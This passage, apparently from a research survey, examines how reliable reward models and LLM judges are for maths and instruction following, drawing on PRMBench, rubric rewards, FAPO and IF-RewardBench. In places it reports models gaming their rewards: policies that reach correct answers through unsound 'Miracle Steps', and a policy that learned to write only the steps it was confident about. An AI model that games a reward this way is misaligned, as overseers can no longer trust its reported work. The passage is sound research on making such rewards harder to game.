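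PRISM cut the false-acceptance rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the share of correct steps rejected from about 4% to 13%. The benchmark's overall score rose from 65.5 to 68.0. On ProcessBench, PRISM made the model stricter but not better overall. On the MATH problems, the retrained model located 72.6% of the errors, up from 67.0%, but passed only 82.0% of the sound solutions, down from 91.1%. Its average score over the four ProcessBench collections fell from 73% to 72%, although Agrawal and colleagues claim an improvement in their abstract.

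A stricter judge can still be useful even if it rejects some correct answers. If a fifth of a policy's answers are correct, and a judge passes all of them along with half of the wrong ones, only a third of the answers it passes are correct. Drawing more answers doesn't change that share. A stricter judge that rejects half of the correct answers but passes no wrong ones only makes the search longer.

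Ding and colleagues also found judges that flag correct solutions as flawed. They took the ProcessBench solutions that end on the correct answer and asked judges which of them contained an error. Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged 98% of the flawed solutions, but only 69% of its flags were right. Many of its objections were trivial, such as a fraction left unsimplified. Even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which accepts most wrong steps on PRMBench, caught 84% of the flawed solutions here. Both results are possible because a single low step score is enough to flag a whole solution. PRMBench also counts needless and circular steps as errors, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does worst on those.

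### Six unsound routes to a correct answer

Solutions with a correct result but a flawed derivation matter most for training, because an answer key gives them full reward. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified the flaws in such solutions in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, with rewards from an answer key. The trained model answered 170 competition problems four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a first list of flaws, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics checked the solutions and revised the list.

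| Flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 34 | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x \neq 0$; the solution is $x = 2$, so no harm results |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Overgeneralization | 21 | Sees that $n^2+n$ is even for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares it even for every $n$ |
| Miracle Step | 21 | After confused working, writes the correct $x = 1003$ with no derivation |
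| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the triangle with the largest area happens to be |
| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ |

These flaws vary in seriousness. A teacher might take off one mark for the unchecked division and most of the marks for the Miracle Step. The most frequent flaw is also one of the mildest. Numerical coincidences and Miracle Steps, in which the derivation provides no support for the answer, account for 43 of the 131 cases.

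Mang and colleagues suspected that Miracle Steps come from memorized answers. To test this, they made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. Many of the problems come from AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses at one of those problems would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. The model could evidently produce some answers without deriving them, but the test can't show whether it had memorized particular problems or was good at guessing which numbers are likely.

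Other evidence suggests that models don't always depend on the reasoning they write. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much its answer changed. After training on answer correctness alone, the reasoning mattered less to the answer on 19 of 40 tasks.

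### The leading models of 2025

Mang and colleagues next tested whether stronger models make the same mistakes. They picked 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound derivation. Four leading models answered each problem once, and annotators checked the solutions that reached the correct answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Unsound derivations among them |
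|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

One problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers $(a, b)$ satisfy $(1+2a)(2+2b)(2a+b) = 32ab$. The only such pair is $a = 1/2$, $b = 1$. Claude found it by trial, tried a few others that failed, and declared it unique. It is easy to check that the pair works, since substituting it gives 16 on both sides, but a proof must also rule out every other pair, and Claude's solution did not. GPT-5 also failed this problem because it did not consider a zero denominator while simplifying.

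These percentages are probably higher than the models' rates of unsound reasoning on typical problems. The 32 problems are ones where a weak model could reach the right answer but couldn't derive it, so the selection favors problems that can be answered with a guess or a shortcut. The samples are also small. GPT-5 had 4 cases in 29, so its true rate on problems like these could be anywhere from about 6% to 31%. Some of o4-mini's 12 cases may be omissions rather than errors, because it tended to abbreviate its working. The comparison between models is more informative, since the same annotators judged all four on the same problems. GPT-5 did clearly better than o4-mini, but still gave an incomplete derivation as a solution several times.

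### Rewarding the derivation with a rubric

Mang and colleagues built the Rubric Reward Model to stop rewarding such solutions. It scores a solution from 0 to 10 against criteria written for that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics. Each criterion had to be something a grader can observe, such as an explicit check of a constraint or a stated link between two steps, and had to avoid favoring one method of solution. The researchers dropped problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer.

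Gemini then scored solutions from weak and strong models against these rubrics, which produced the training data. The reward model, another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, first learned to imitate Gemini's assessments. It then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{predicted}} - s_{\text{Gemini}}|}{10}$$

so that a score of 7 where Gemini gave 9 earned 0.8. In a comparison of methods for detecting flawed solutions, on a scale where 1 means no missed flaws and no false alarms, the finished model reached 0.69. A process reward model reached 0.38. A small general model that received the list of six flaws but no rubric reached 0.55. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions to which the rubric model gave full marks were flawed.

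Mang and colleagues trained two copies of the 4-billion-parameter policy on about 9,000 problems, one with the answer-key reward and one with the rubric score. They compared the two models by Verified Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has both a correct answer and a derivation that Gemini accepts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts at each, this share was 26.7% (8 problems) for the answer-key model and 62.6% (about 19 problems) for the rubric model. The share of problems with at least one correct final answer, whether or not the derivation was sound, was also higher for the rubric model, at 84% compared with 58%. Gemini counted 50 Miracle Steps in the rubric model's solutions, compared with 175 in the other model's, and about half as many neglected preconditions. The rubric model made more irrelevant errors, 118 compared with 67, which the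 researchers attribute to its longer and more detailed solutions.

The human checks show a smaller improvement. Annotators graded solutions with correct answers from both policies and found flaws in 152 of 403 (38%) from the policy trained on the answer key and 153 of 457 (33%) from the one trained on rubrics. The rubric policy produced a larger number of sound solutions, but its correct answers were only slightly more likely to have sound derivations. The 71% figure also leaves out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full rubric marks, since the reward couldn't have discouraged those.

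Verified Pass@1024 scores are probably too high, because Gemini sometimes accepts flawed solutions. It accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that the annotators found flawed, or 3%. That rate is low, but a problem counts as solved if Gemini accepts even one attempt. If a policy produced 100 flawed solutions with the right answer, and Gemini's errors were independent, Gemini would have a 95% chance of accepting at least one. These errors raise both policies' scores, so they don't by themselves explain the gap between the two.

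Gemini also wrote the rubrics, scored the training data and graded the results. This could have favored the rubric policy, although the annotators found that Gemini wrongly rejected sound solutions from both policies at nearly the same rate (17% and 16%). Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the rubrics helped or just the supervision by a much stronger model. To find out, they would have needed to train another policy on Gemini's scores without rubrics.

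### Half credit for flawed solutions

Ding and colleagues kept the answer key but added a penalty for correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge, they found such flaws in 20% to 40% of the correct answers from three language models. As they trained one of these models on answer correctness, its accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed at about 30%. Treating flawed solutions as wrong improved final results but slowed early training, when the model could seldom produce a sound solution. Their method, FAPO, gives a reward of 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer.

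Training compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, so the effect of the 0 reward for flawed solutions changes once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a policy writes eight answers, of which one is sound, three are flawed and four are wrong. The average reward is −3/8, so the flawed solutions are above average and training makes them more likely. If four of the eight are later sound, three flawed and one wrong, the average is +3/8 and training makes the flawed solutions less likely.

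FAPO uses a small judge to find the flaws in solutions. Ding and colleagues trained it on 85,000 solutions in which Qwen3-32B had marked the first error. The judge gets a reward of 1 for a correct verdict on the solution and −1 for an incorrect one. When it correctly reports a flaw, it also gets a penalty that grows with the distance between the step it chose and the marked step. The judge therefore can't get full reward just by guessing that something is wrong, a safeguard that RM-R1's training lacked.

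With a 32-billion-parameter policy, FAPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.9% to 42.4% and reduced the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 15.5% to 7.1%. These shares were measured with Qwen3-32B, the same model that had labelled the judge's training data. In a manual check of 20 correct answers from each of three tests, the number with flawed reasoning also fell, from 15 to 9 out of 60, but the sample is too small to confirm the size of the effect.

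FAPO and the rubric method both give flawed derivations a lower reward. The rubric method needs a strong model to write criteria for every training problem, and its graded scores distinguish a missing check from a Miracle Step. FAPO needs only the correct answers and one trained judge, but it treats all flaws alike.

Rewarding individual steps is riskier. Ding and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the proportion of correct steps before the first error. The policy learned to write down only the steps it was confident about, which produced the jumps the researchers wanted to remove. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a similar problem in a model with half a billion parameters. Rewarding steps that matched a reference solution gave 64% accuracy, compared with 54% for rewarding final answers. But in a sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the solutions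 under the step reward were logically valid, compared with 40% under the answer reward.

### Why the reported rates differ

By contrast, a 2026 study of natural-language feedback found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Differences in the problems, the models or the graders could each explain the gap, and the human grades that Mang and colleagues collected help distinguish between these explanations.

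Problem difficulty has a large effect on how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning. With the same two policies and annotators, the rate was 14% on problems from MATH-500, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. Difficulty isn't the only factor, since AMC is an easier American competition than AIME but had a higher rate. Still, MATH-500 had by far the lowest rate, and a policy is less likely to use a shortcut when it can derive the answer.

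The measured rate of flawed solutions also depends on the grader. The annotators found flaws in 14% of the MATH-500 solutions, while Gemini found them in 30% of the same solutions. Across all four sets of problems, Gemini rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that the annotators considered sound. Mang and colleagues say it makes very few spurious accusations, but about a quarter of its flags were spurious by their own human standard. The 20% to 40% that Ding and colleagues report also comes from a language model. A study that counted only invalid steps, and not missing checks such as $x \neq 0$, would get a lower rate still.

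The effect of the model is harder to measure. GPT-5's rate was less than a third of o4-mini's on the 32 selected problems, and Mang and colleagues' other figures come from policies with only 4 billion parameters. A stronger model on MATH-500, graded only for invalid steps, could plausibly have a rate near zero. Answer format also affects the rate. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, human checkers found flaws in 10 of 20 correct answers from the 32-billion-parameter policy trained without FAPO, compared with 5 of 40 on two years of AIME problems.

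A very low rate of unsound derivations among correct answers on MATH-500 therefore does not rule out high rates elsewhere, and it is a poor guide to training on problems at the edge of a policy's ability. On OlympiadBench, about half of the correct answers from Mang and colleagues' small policies had unsound derivations, and grading by answer key alone would have rewarded them all.

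## Tests of noticing a broken instruction

A solution can be correct at every step and still ignore part of what the user asked for. To catch this, a judge has to find each requirement in the prompt and check the answer against it, whether it is a word limit or a request to sound like a friendly teacher. Some tests give the judge several answers and count how often it prefers the one that follows the instructions. Others give it a list of the requirements and have it judge whether an answer meets each one.

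### One compliant answer among four

RewardBench 2 tests this skill in a part that Malik and colleagues call Precise Instruction Following. They took 160 questions that people had asked a chatbot and added one constraint to each. Each item has one answer that satisfies the constraint and three that don't, which a small program verified. The team also checked by hand that complying hadn't made the answer worse in other respects. One item asks for the root meaning of the word "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Its three rejected answers all contain emojis but leave some sentences without one.

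Random guessing would score 25%. The best judge, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 66.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9%. Of the benchmark's top 21 judges overall, 14 scored below 50% on this part. Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%, so by the guessing formula it recognised the compliant answer in about 23% of the items.

Larger reward models did no better at this. Malik and colleagues built two on Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The larger one did better on maths but scored 41.9% on instructions, against 44.4% for the smaller one. With 160 items, that difference could easily be chance, but the result makes a large benefit from size unlikely.

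The same judges rarely fail when an answer is about the wrong thing. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 40.3% on added constraints and 93.2% on staying on topic. Malik and colleagues made the off-topic answers with a method from LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMBar as the first benchmark for judges of instruction following. LLMBar has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other subtly departs from it. The best judges now choose correctly on nearly 90% of its adversarial pairs, so it no longer distinguishes well between them.

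Newer general models have also improved on RewardBench 2. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reran the instruction part and measured 79.4% for Gemini-3-Flash, 71.3% for GPT-5-mini and 68.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 64.4% for the best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Further training can also raise a judge's score on this part, but it sometimes lowers the score on other parts. The adaptation method in *VERA* (2026) improved Qwen3 judges on the instruction part, but the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the safety part fell from 81% to 50%.

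Each of these prompts adds one constraint that a program can check, so a developer could enforce it without a judge. Judges matter more for prompts that combine several requirements, some of which no program can verify.

### Ranking answers by the constraints they meet

Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench from prompts of that kind. It has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Of these, 393 are single messages, 202 are conversations in which earlier requests still apply, and 247 include a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Sixteen language models wrote the 6,011 answers, with a single model writing all the answers to each instruction. Programs checked some constraints, and 22 trained annotators checked the rest. Two annotators judged each answer independently, and an inspector resolved their disagreements.

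The benchmark ranks one answer above another only if the first is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. Suppose a user asks a model to explain fractions to a nine-year-old in at most 40 words, use food as the example and end with a question. The model writes three answers.

| Constraint | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 40 words | Met | Broken | Broken |
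| Suits a nine-year-old | Met | Met | Met |
| Uses food as the example | Met | Met | Met |
| Ends with a question | Broken | Broken | Met |
| Share met | 75% | 50% | 75% |

A ranks above B because it also keeps to the word limit, and C ranks above B because it also ends with a question. A and C can't be ranked against each other, since each meets a constraint that the other breaks. Some users would care more about the length and others about the question.

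A judge's score is Kendall's $\tau_b$, a rank correlation. Let $n$ be the number of ranked pairs, $n_+$ the number that the judge orders correctly, $n_-$ the number that it reverses and $t$ the number that it ties. Over the ranked pairs, the correlation is

$$\tau_b = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{\sqrt{n\,(n-t)}}$$

Now suppose a judge never counts words and so misses both length violations. It credits A and B with 75% of the constraints each and C with 100%. It correctly puts C above B but ties A with B, so $\tau_b = 1/\sqrt{2 \times 1} = 0.71$. If it had reversed A and B, its score would be 0, which is also the average for guessing. A judge that gives no ties orders a share $(1+\tau_b)/2$ of the ranked pairs correctly, so a score of 0.5 means it orders 75% of them correctly.

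The judge's mistake also put C above A. This doesn't affect the judge's score because the benchmark doesn't rank that pair, but in training, the policy would get a higher reward for C than for A only because the judge had overlooked C's length.

To make the comparisons cleaner, Wen and colleagues had annotators remove pairs in which the less compliant answer was better in some other way, such as its writing, or in which both answers broke a constraint but to different degrees. This left 9,145 pairs, about 71% of the candidates. The more compliant answer is longer in 49% of them, so a judge gains no advantage by preferring longer answers.

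### With and without a list of constraints

The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, the judge gets a checklist of the constraints and decides whether the answer follows each one. The answer's score is the share of constraints it follows. In the second, the judge gets no checklist and assesses the answers as a whole. General models do this by comparing every pair of answers, while scalar reward models score each answer as usual.

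| Judge | Kind | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | | 0.755 | Not tested |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Prompted | 0.609 | Not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Prompted | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | Prompted | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | Prompted | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Prompted | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | Not applicable | 0.133 |
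| RM-R1 (32B) | Generative | Not applicable | 0.052 |

No dedicated reward model reached 0.2. Their scores aren't fairly comparable with Gemini-3-Pro's 0.609, because Gemini-3-Pro had the checklist. The gap is still large without a checklist: Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.513 and the best reward model 0.133, which means they ranked about 76% and 57% of the pairs correctly. RM-R1, which did so well on maths by solving the problem first, is close to guessing here.

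The removed pairs help explain these low scores. Since the less compliant answer isn't better written and usually isn't longer, reward models can't often be choosing it for those qualities. They probably either miss the broken constraint or give it almost no weight. Judges differ in how much weight they give to following instructions. Cao and colleagues estimate, for example, that Gemma-4-31B gives it more weight than correctness.

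A checklist helped every general model on average. On single messages, however, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.561 with the checklist and 0.589 without it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also did slightly better without it. On conversations, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.599 with the checklist and 0.460 without it. Strong judges can evidently extract the constraints from a single message themselves, and benefit from a checklist mainly when the constraints are spread over several turns or a system prompt.

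### Missed violations

Even with a checklist, judges are much better at confirming that an answer follows a constraint than at noticing that it doesn't. Wen and colleagues measured the two abilities with separate F1 scores. The F1 for "not followed" is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "not followed" verdicts that are right and the share of real violations that the judge catches. The F1 for "followed" works the same way.

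Annotators marked 74.6% of the constraints as followed. A judge that always answers "followed" is therefore right 74.6% of the time and finds every followed constraint, so over the whole pool its F1 for "followed" is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.746 \times 1}{0.746 + 1} = 0.85$$

Its F1 for violations is 0. Qwen-3-32B scored 0.853 on followed constraints, no better than this useless judge.

The F1 scores also allow a rough estimate of how many violations each judge catches. The last two columns of the table give the counts that would produce both scores in a pool of 1,000 constraints, of which 254 are broken. Wen and colleagues averaged their scores over instructions instead of pooling the constraints, so the counts are only a guide.

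| Grader | F1, followed | F1, violated | Violations caught, of 254 | False alarms, of 746 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 170 | 35 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 150 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 95 | 30 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 60 | 50 |
| Always "followed" | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judges raise similar numbers of false alarms and differ mostly in how many violations they miss. Gemini-3-Pro misses about 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 160. Each miss can turn a real difference between two answers into a tie, as it did between A and B. The human annotators missed about 80, some of which were probably close calls, since the annotators who made the labels also disagreed at times.

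### When judges are too strict

Newer models and different prompts can shift the balance towards false alarms. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between "yes", "partial" and "no" for whether an answer meets a constraint. The answers fully meet 555 of the benchmark's 653 constraints, partly meet 33 and break 65. One request is for two sentences without the letter "e". The answer has two grammatical sentences, but the second ends with "a lone tree", so the correct labels are two "yes" and one "no".

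Always answering "yes" would be right for 85.0% of these constraints, and eight of the eleven judge settings did worse. GPT-5.2 without reasoning was right on 77.5%, with about 147 errors. Only 98 constraints aren't fully met, so in at least 49 of those errors, GPT-5.2 judged a fully met constraint to be unmet or only partly met. The prompt told the judges to be strict, which may have contributed.

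Accuracy is a poor measure when most labels are "yes", so Lee and colleagues also averaged the F1 scores of the three verdicts. Always answering "yes" would score 0.31 on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest at 0.64, although its accuracy was below 85%. Most judges labelled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial", so they can give full credit to answers that only partly comply, even while being too harsh on compliant ones.

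Judges do better when the violation is blatant. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had strong models write one answer meant to obey the constraint and one meant to break it. Four open judges caught 98% to 99% of the answers meant to break the constraint, but accepted only 85% to 91% of those meant to obey it. The researchers had discarded constraints on which judges tended to disagree, and three of the four judges had helped with that selection. A model told to break a rule probably also breaks it more openly than one that forgets it. Some of the rejected answers that were meant to comply may have actually broken the constraint, since the researchers checked only a subset of the answers by hand.

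The most extreme case of over-flagging comes from *PROBE* (2026), which concerns agents that use software tools under written rules. Its judge reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while two human annotators found violations in 20%. The judge missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about three quarters of its reports were wrong. If such a judge were used as a reward, most of the behavior it punished would be compliant.

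These results are consistent with the low catch rates on IF-RewardBench, because they show that a judge's prompt and the way an answer fails affect whether the judge errs towards accepting or rejecting answers. The violations on IF-RewardBench are the closest to those a judge encounters in training, because they arose when models tried to comply and failed.

### The constraints that judges miss most

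Wen and colleagues sorted their constraints into seven categories. Judges were most reliable on numbers and format, such as a maximum length or a bulleted list. They were least reliable on style and situation, where the gap between judges and humans was also widest. Situation constraints set a role or scenario, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the war. The researchers suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may not suit style and situation constraints, because an answer can partly capture a role.

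How constraints are combined also affects how hard they are to check. Judges found it harder to check a chain of tasks, each with its own requirements, or a condition such as "describe the painting in English if it contains an animal, and otherwise in Chinese". To check a condition, the judge first has to work out which branch applies, and a mistake there makes the rest of the check unreliable. Some combinations are also hard for programs to check. A program can easily count words, but to check a request for ten titles of at most eight words each, it has to recognise which parts of the answer are titles.

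*RubricEval* gives weaker evidence that combined instructions are difficult. Pan and colleagues collected 3,486 yes-or-no checks and separated out 1,452 hard ones, on which four capable judges had disagreed even after a second look. On the hard set, Gemini-3-Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 83%, GPT-5.1 72% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 56%, where guessing earns 50%. Pan and colleagues call combined instructions the most challenging type, and 9 of the 12 judges did worst on them by average F1 score, but only 5 did by balanced accuracy, which corrects for unequal numbers of yes and no labels. Two other language models supplied the labels for the hard set. In a check of 160 cases from the whole benchmark, human annotators agreed with the labels 85% of the time, so a judge that scores in the eighties may be near the limit of what the labels can measure.

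In 50 of the IF-RewardBench instructions, the system prompt and the user contradict each other. For example, one system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks for at least two sentences in single ones. Under the benchmark's rules the system prompt takes priority, but most judges preferred the answer that obeyed the user. On these instructions, without a checklist, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.47 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.49, both far worse than guessing. Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.16.

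For some judges, those 50 conflicts account for nearly all the difficulty of system prompts. If the averages weight each instruction equally, removing the conflicts raises DeepSeek-V3.2's score on system-prompt instructions from 0.21 to about 0.38, close to its 0.40 on single messages. Gemini-3-Flash's score rises from 0.49 to about 0.57, compared with 0.59 on single messages. Wen and colleagues reproduce some of the judges' written verdicts. In the quotation-mark case, GLM-4.6 mentioned both sets of requirements and favored the user's instruction, which was later and more specific. Gemini-3-Flash correctly put the system prompt first in that case, but in another it described the conflict and favored the user's instruction. Both judges had noticed the broken instruction when they chose wrongly, but they applied a different rule about which instruction takes priority. GPT-5-mini's verdicts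 mention only the user's requirements, so it may have overlooked the system prompt. Stating the priority in the judge's prompt might correct a wrong rule, but it wouldn't help a judge that fails to notice a violation.

Long conversations are also harder to judge. Without a checklist, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.59 on single messages but 0.46 on conversations, and performance generally declined when a conversation had four or more turns or an instruction had many constraints. The logs of coding agents are longer still, averaging 49,400 tokens (word pieces) in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares three judges with human annotators on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges agreed well with humans on whether an agent had read files it shouldn't have or used up resources, but they struggled to decide whether it had followed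 its instructions, because that depends on the combined effect of every action in the log.

Answers from stronger models were also harder to judge, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the answers being better and differing less from one another. As a policy improves, its answers will contain fewer obvious violations and more of the kind that current judges miss.

### Longer reasoning and repeated votes

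Judges might miss violations because they don't check carefully enough. To test this, Wen and colleagues turned off reasoning in two models. With a checklist, GLM-4.6 fell from 0.422 to 0.284 and Qwen-3-32B from 0.285 to 0.253. Without a checklist, both fell by only about 0.02. For GLM-4.6, reasoning seems to help far more with verifying a stated constraint than with judging an answer as a whole.

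They also ran each judge several times and took the majority verdict. GLM-4.6 rose from 0.422 to 0.484 with five votes and then stopped improving, far below the human score of 0.755. Qwen-3-32B gained only 0.013 with the checklist and 0.036 without it. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, so the remaining errors are ones the judge makes most of the time and are probably blind spots.

Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit from reasoning in newer models. They tested four judges both with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised each one's average F1 score by 0.02 to 0.05. But it didn't make verdicts more stable. Over five runs, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict at least once on 14.7% of the constraints with reasoning and on 9.5% without.

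Asking the judge about one constraint at a time also helps. Pan and colleagues report higher accuracy from separate checks than from one pass over the whole list, and less variation between judges when they combined separate checks with written reasoning. The drawback is that an instruction with six constraints needs six calls to the judge for every answer.

### Choosing the best of eight answers

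Wen and colleagues also tested whether a good score on their benchmark predicts better choices in practice. They took 300 new instructions from an online chat service and had a language model write eight answers to each. Fifteen judges then picked the best answer to each instruction, and human annotators determined what share of the constraints the chosen answers met.

IF-RewardBench predicted the best-of-8 results better than the older benchmarks did. Using the published scores without a checklist, it puts 96 of the 105 possible pairs of the fifteen judges in the same order as the best-of-8 test, compared with 85 for LLMBar and 84 for the instruction part of RewardBench 2. Part of the advantage may come from its similarity to the test, because some of its own instructions came from real use of a chat service and the annotators followed the same procedure.

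The judges differed little in practice. The answers GPT-5-mini chose met 85.7% of the constraints, the highest share in this test. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's choices met 81.7%, and those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose rankings on the benchmark did not correlate with the correct order, met 79.6%. Each judge chose among eight answers from the same model, which limits how much a better judge can help, since all eight may break the same constraint.

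## Experiments that change one part of the input

Benchmark accuracy doesn't show which features of a prompt or an answer a judge relied on. For example, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in the maths part of the original RewardBench, the correct solutions often put the final result in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after "# Answer". A judge that prefers boxed results could get many of those items right without checking any mathematics.

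Researchers test what a judge relies on by changing one feature, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the score changes. For example, the 30-word fraction answer breaks the user's 20-word limit. Raising the limit in the prompt to 40 words makes the same answer compliant. If the score stays the same, the judge isn't using the limit, at least for this answer.

The result of changing one part of the input is easy to interpret when it is clear whether the score should change. For example, the score should change when the prompt has a new word limit, but not when a stray web link is added after the question. Deleting the question is harder to interpret because it is unclear what score a solution deserves without the problem.

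### Scoring solutions without the question

That deletion is the central experiment of Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They tested four mathematics reward models, which estimate how likely a solution is to be correct. Two are Skywork process reward models built on Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The other two, an outcome reward model and a process reward model, are built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For the process models, they used the score of the last step. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench, the Chinese university entrance exam and Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems.

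They made six changes to the input and measured how far each one moved the score, in either direction. In this part, the policy and the reward model each had 1.5 billion parameters, and the policy wrote 32 solutions to each question.

| Change | Example, for a solution that reduces 16/36 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Question removed | The judge sees only the solution | Generally the smallest |
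| Question swapped | The solution stands under an unrelated problem | Moderate, larger on GSM8K |
| Numbers altered | The question now asks about 21/58 | Larger than for a swapped question, especially on GSM8K |
| First half of the steps removed | The solution starts in the middle | Larger than for a missing question |
| Last half of the steps removed | The solution breaks off | Often larger than for a missing first half |
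| All steps removed | Only the final 4/9 remains | The largest of the four removals |

In practice, the ranking of the solutions to a question matters more than their exact scores. Xu and colleagues compared rankings before and after each change to the input, for sets of 4 to 32 solutions to MATH-500 and OlympiadBench problems. Removing the question changed the rankings least, much less than removing the first half of the steps.

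They then used the reward models for best-of-N sampling. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions generated by a 7-billion-parameter policy, and the Llama models chose from 8 solutions generated by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions across four of the datasets.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama, outcome | Llama, process |
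|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Full input | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6% | 64.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Question swapped | 65.4% | 64.7% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The researchers conclude from these results that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem in the prompt.

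### Whether the models ignore the question

Selecting solutions with the small Skywork model raised accuracy from 64.4% to 66.5%, but only to 66.1% when the model wasn't given the question, a loss of about a fifth of the 2.1-point gain. The Llama outcome model lost 3.0 points of its 10.4-point gain, or 29%. These shares are noisy. With 4 samples instead of 16, the small Skywork model lost half of its gain, but with 8 samples it lost only a ninth. On MATH-500 with 16 samples, it did slightly better without the question, picking 430 correct solutions instead of 427.

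Swapping the question removed all the benefit of both Llama models and nearly all the benefit of the larger Skywork model. The Llama models then did slightly worse than no selection. Only the smallest model kept about half of its benefit. The swap would have made no difference to a model that ignored the question, so most of these models do use the question when they have it.

A better explanation for the removal result is that a solution usually contains most of what a judge needs. The fraction answer begins "To simplify 16/64", which restates the problem. Many errors are also visible in the working. A judge can reject the cancelling of the sixes without knowing what the user asked. The judge needs the question when a solution correctly solves the wrong problem, for instance because the policy misread 16/64 as 16/46. Such misreadings are probably a small share of the errors in these datasets,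 so removing the question makes little difference.

Altering the numbers creates this case, because a solution that was correct now answers a different problem. A good judge should lower its score sharply, and the scores did change a lot. They changed most on GSM8K, the easiest set, where the policy probably had the most correct solutions to begin with. A judge that compares the solution with the question would behave this way. But the evidence is incomplete, because the researchers measured the size of the change and not its direction, and they didn't run best-of-N sampling with altered numbers.

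One result does support their view. Replacing the question with a different one changed the scores less than altering its numbers did, even though a solution to an unrelated problem is at least as wrong as one with mismatched numbers. The small model they tested seems to compare specific numbers more reliably than it checks whether the solution addresses the problem.

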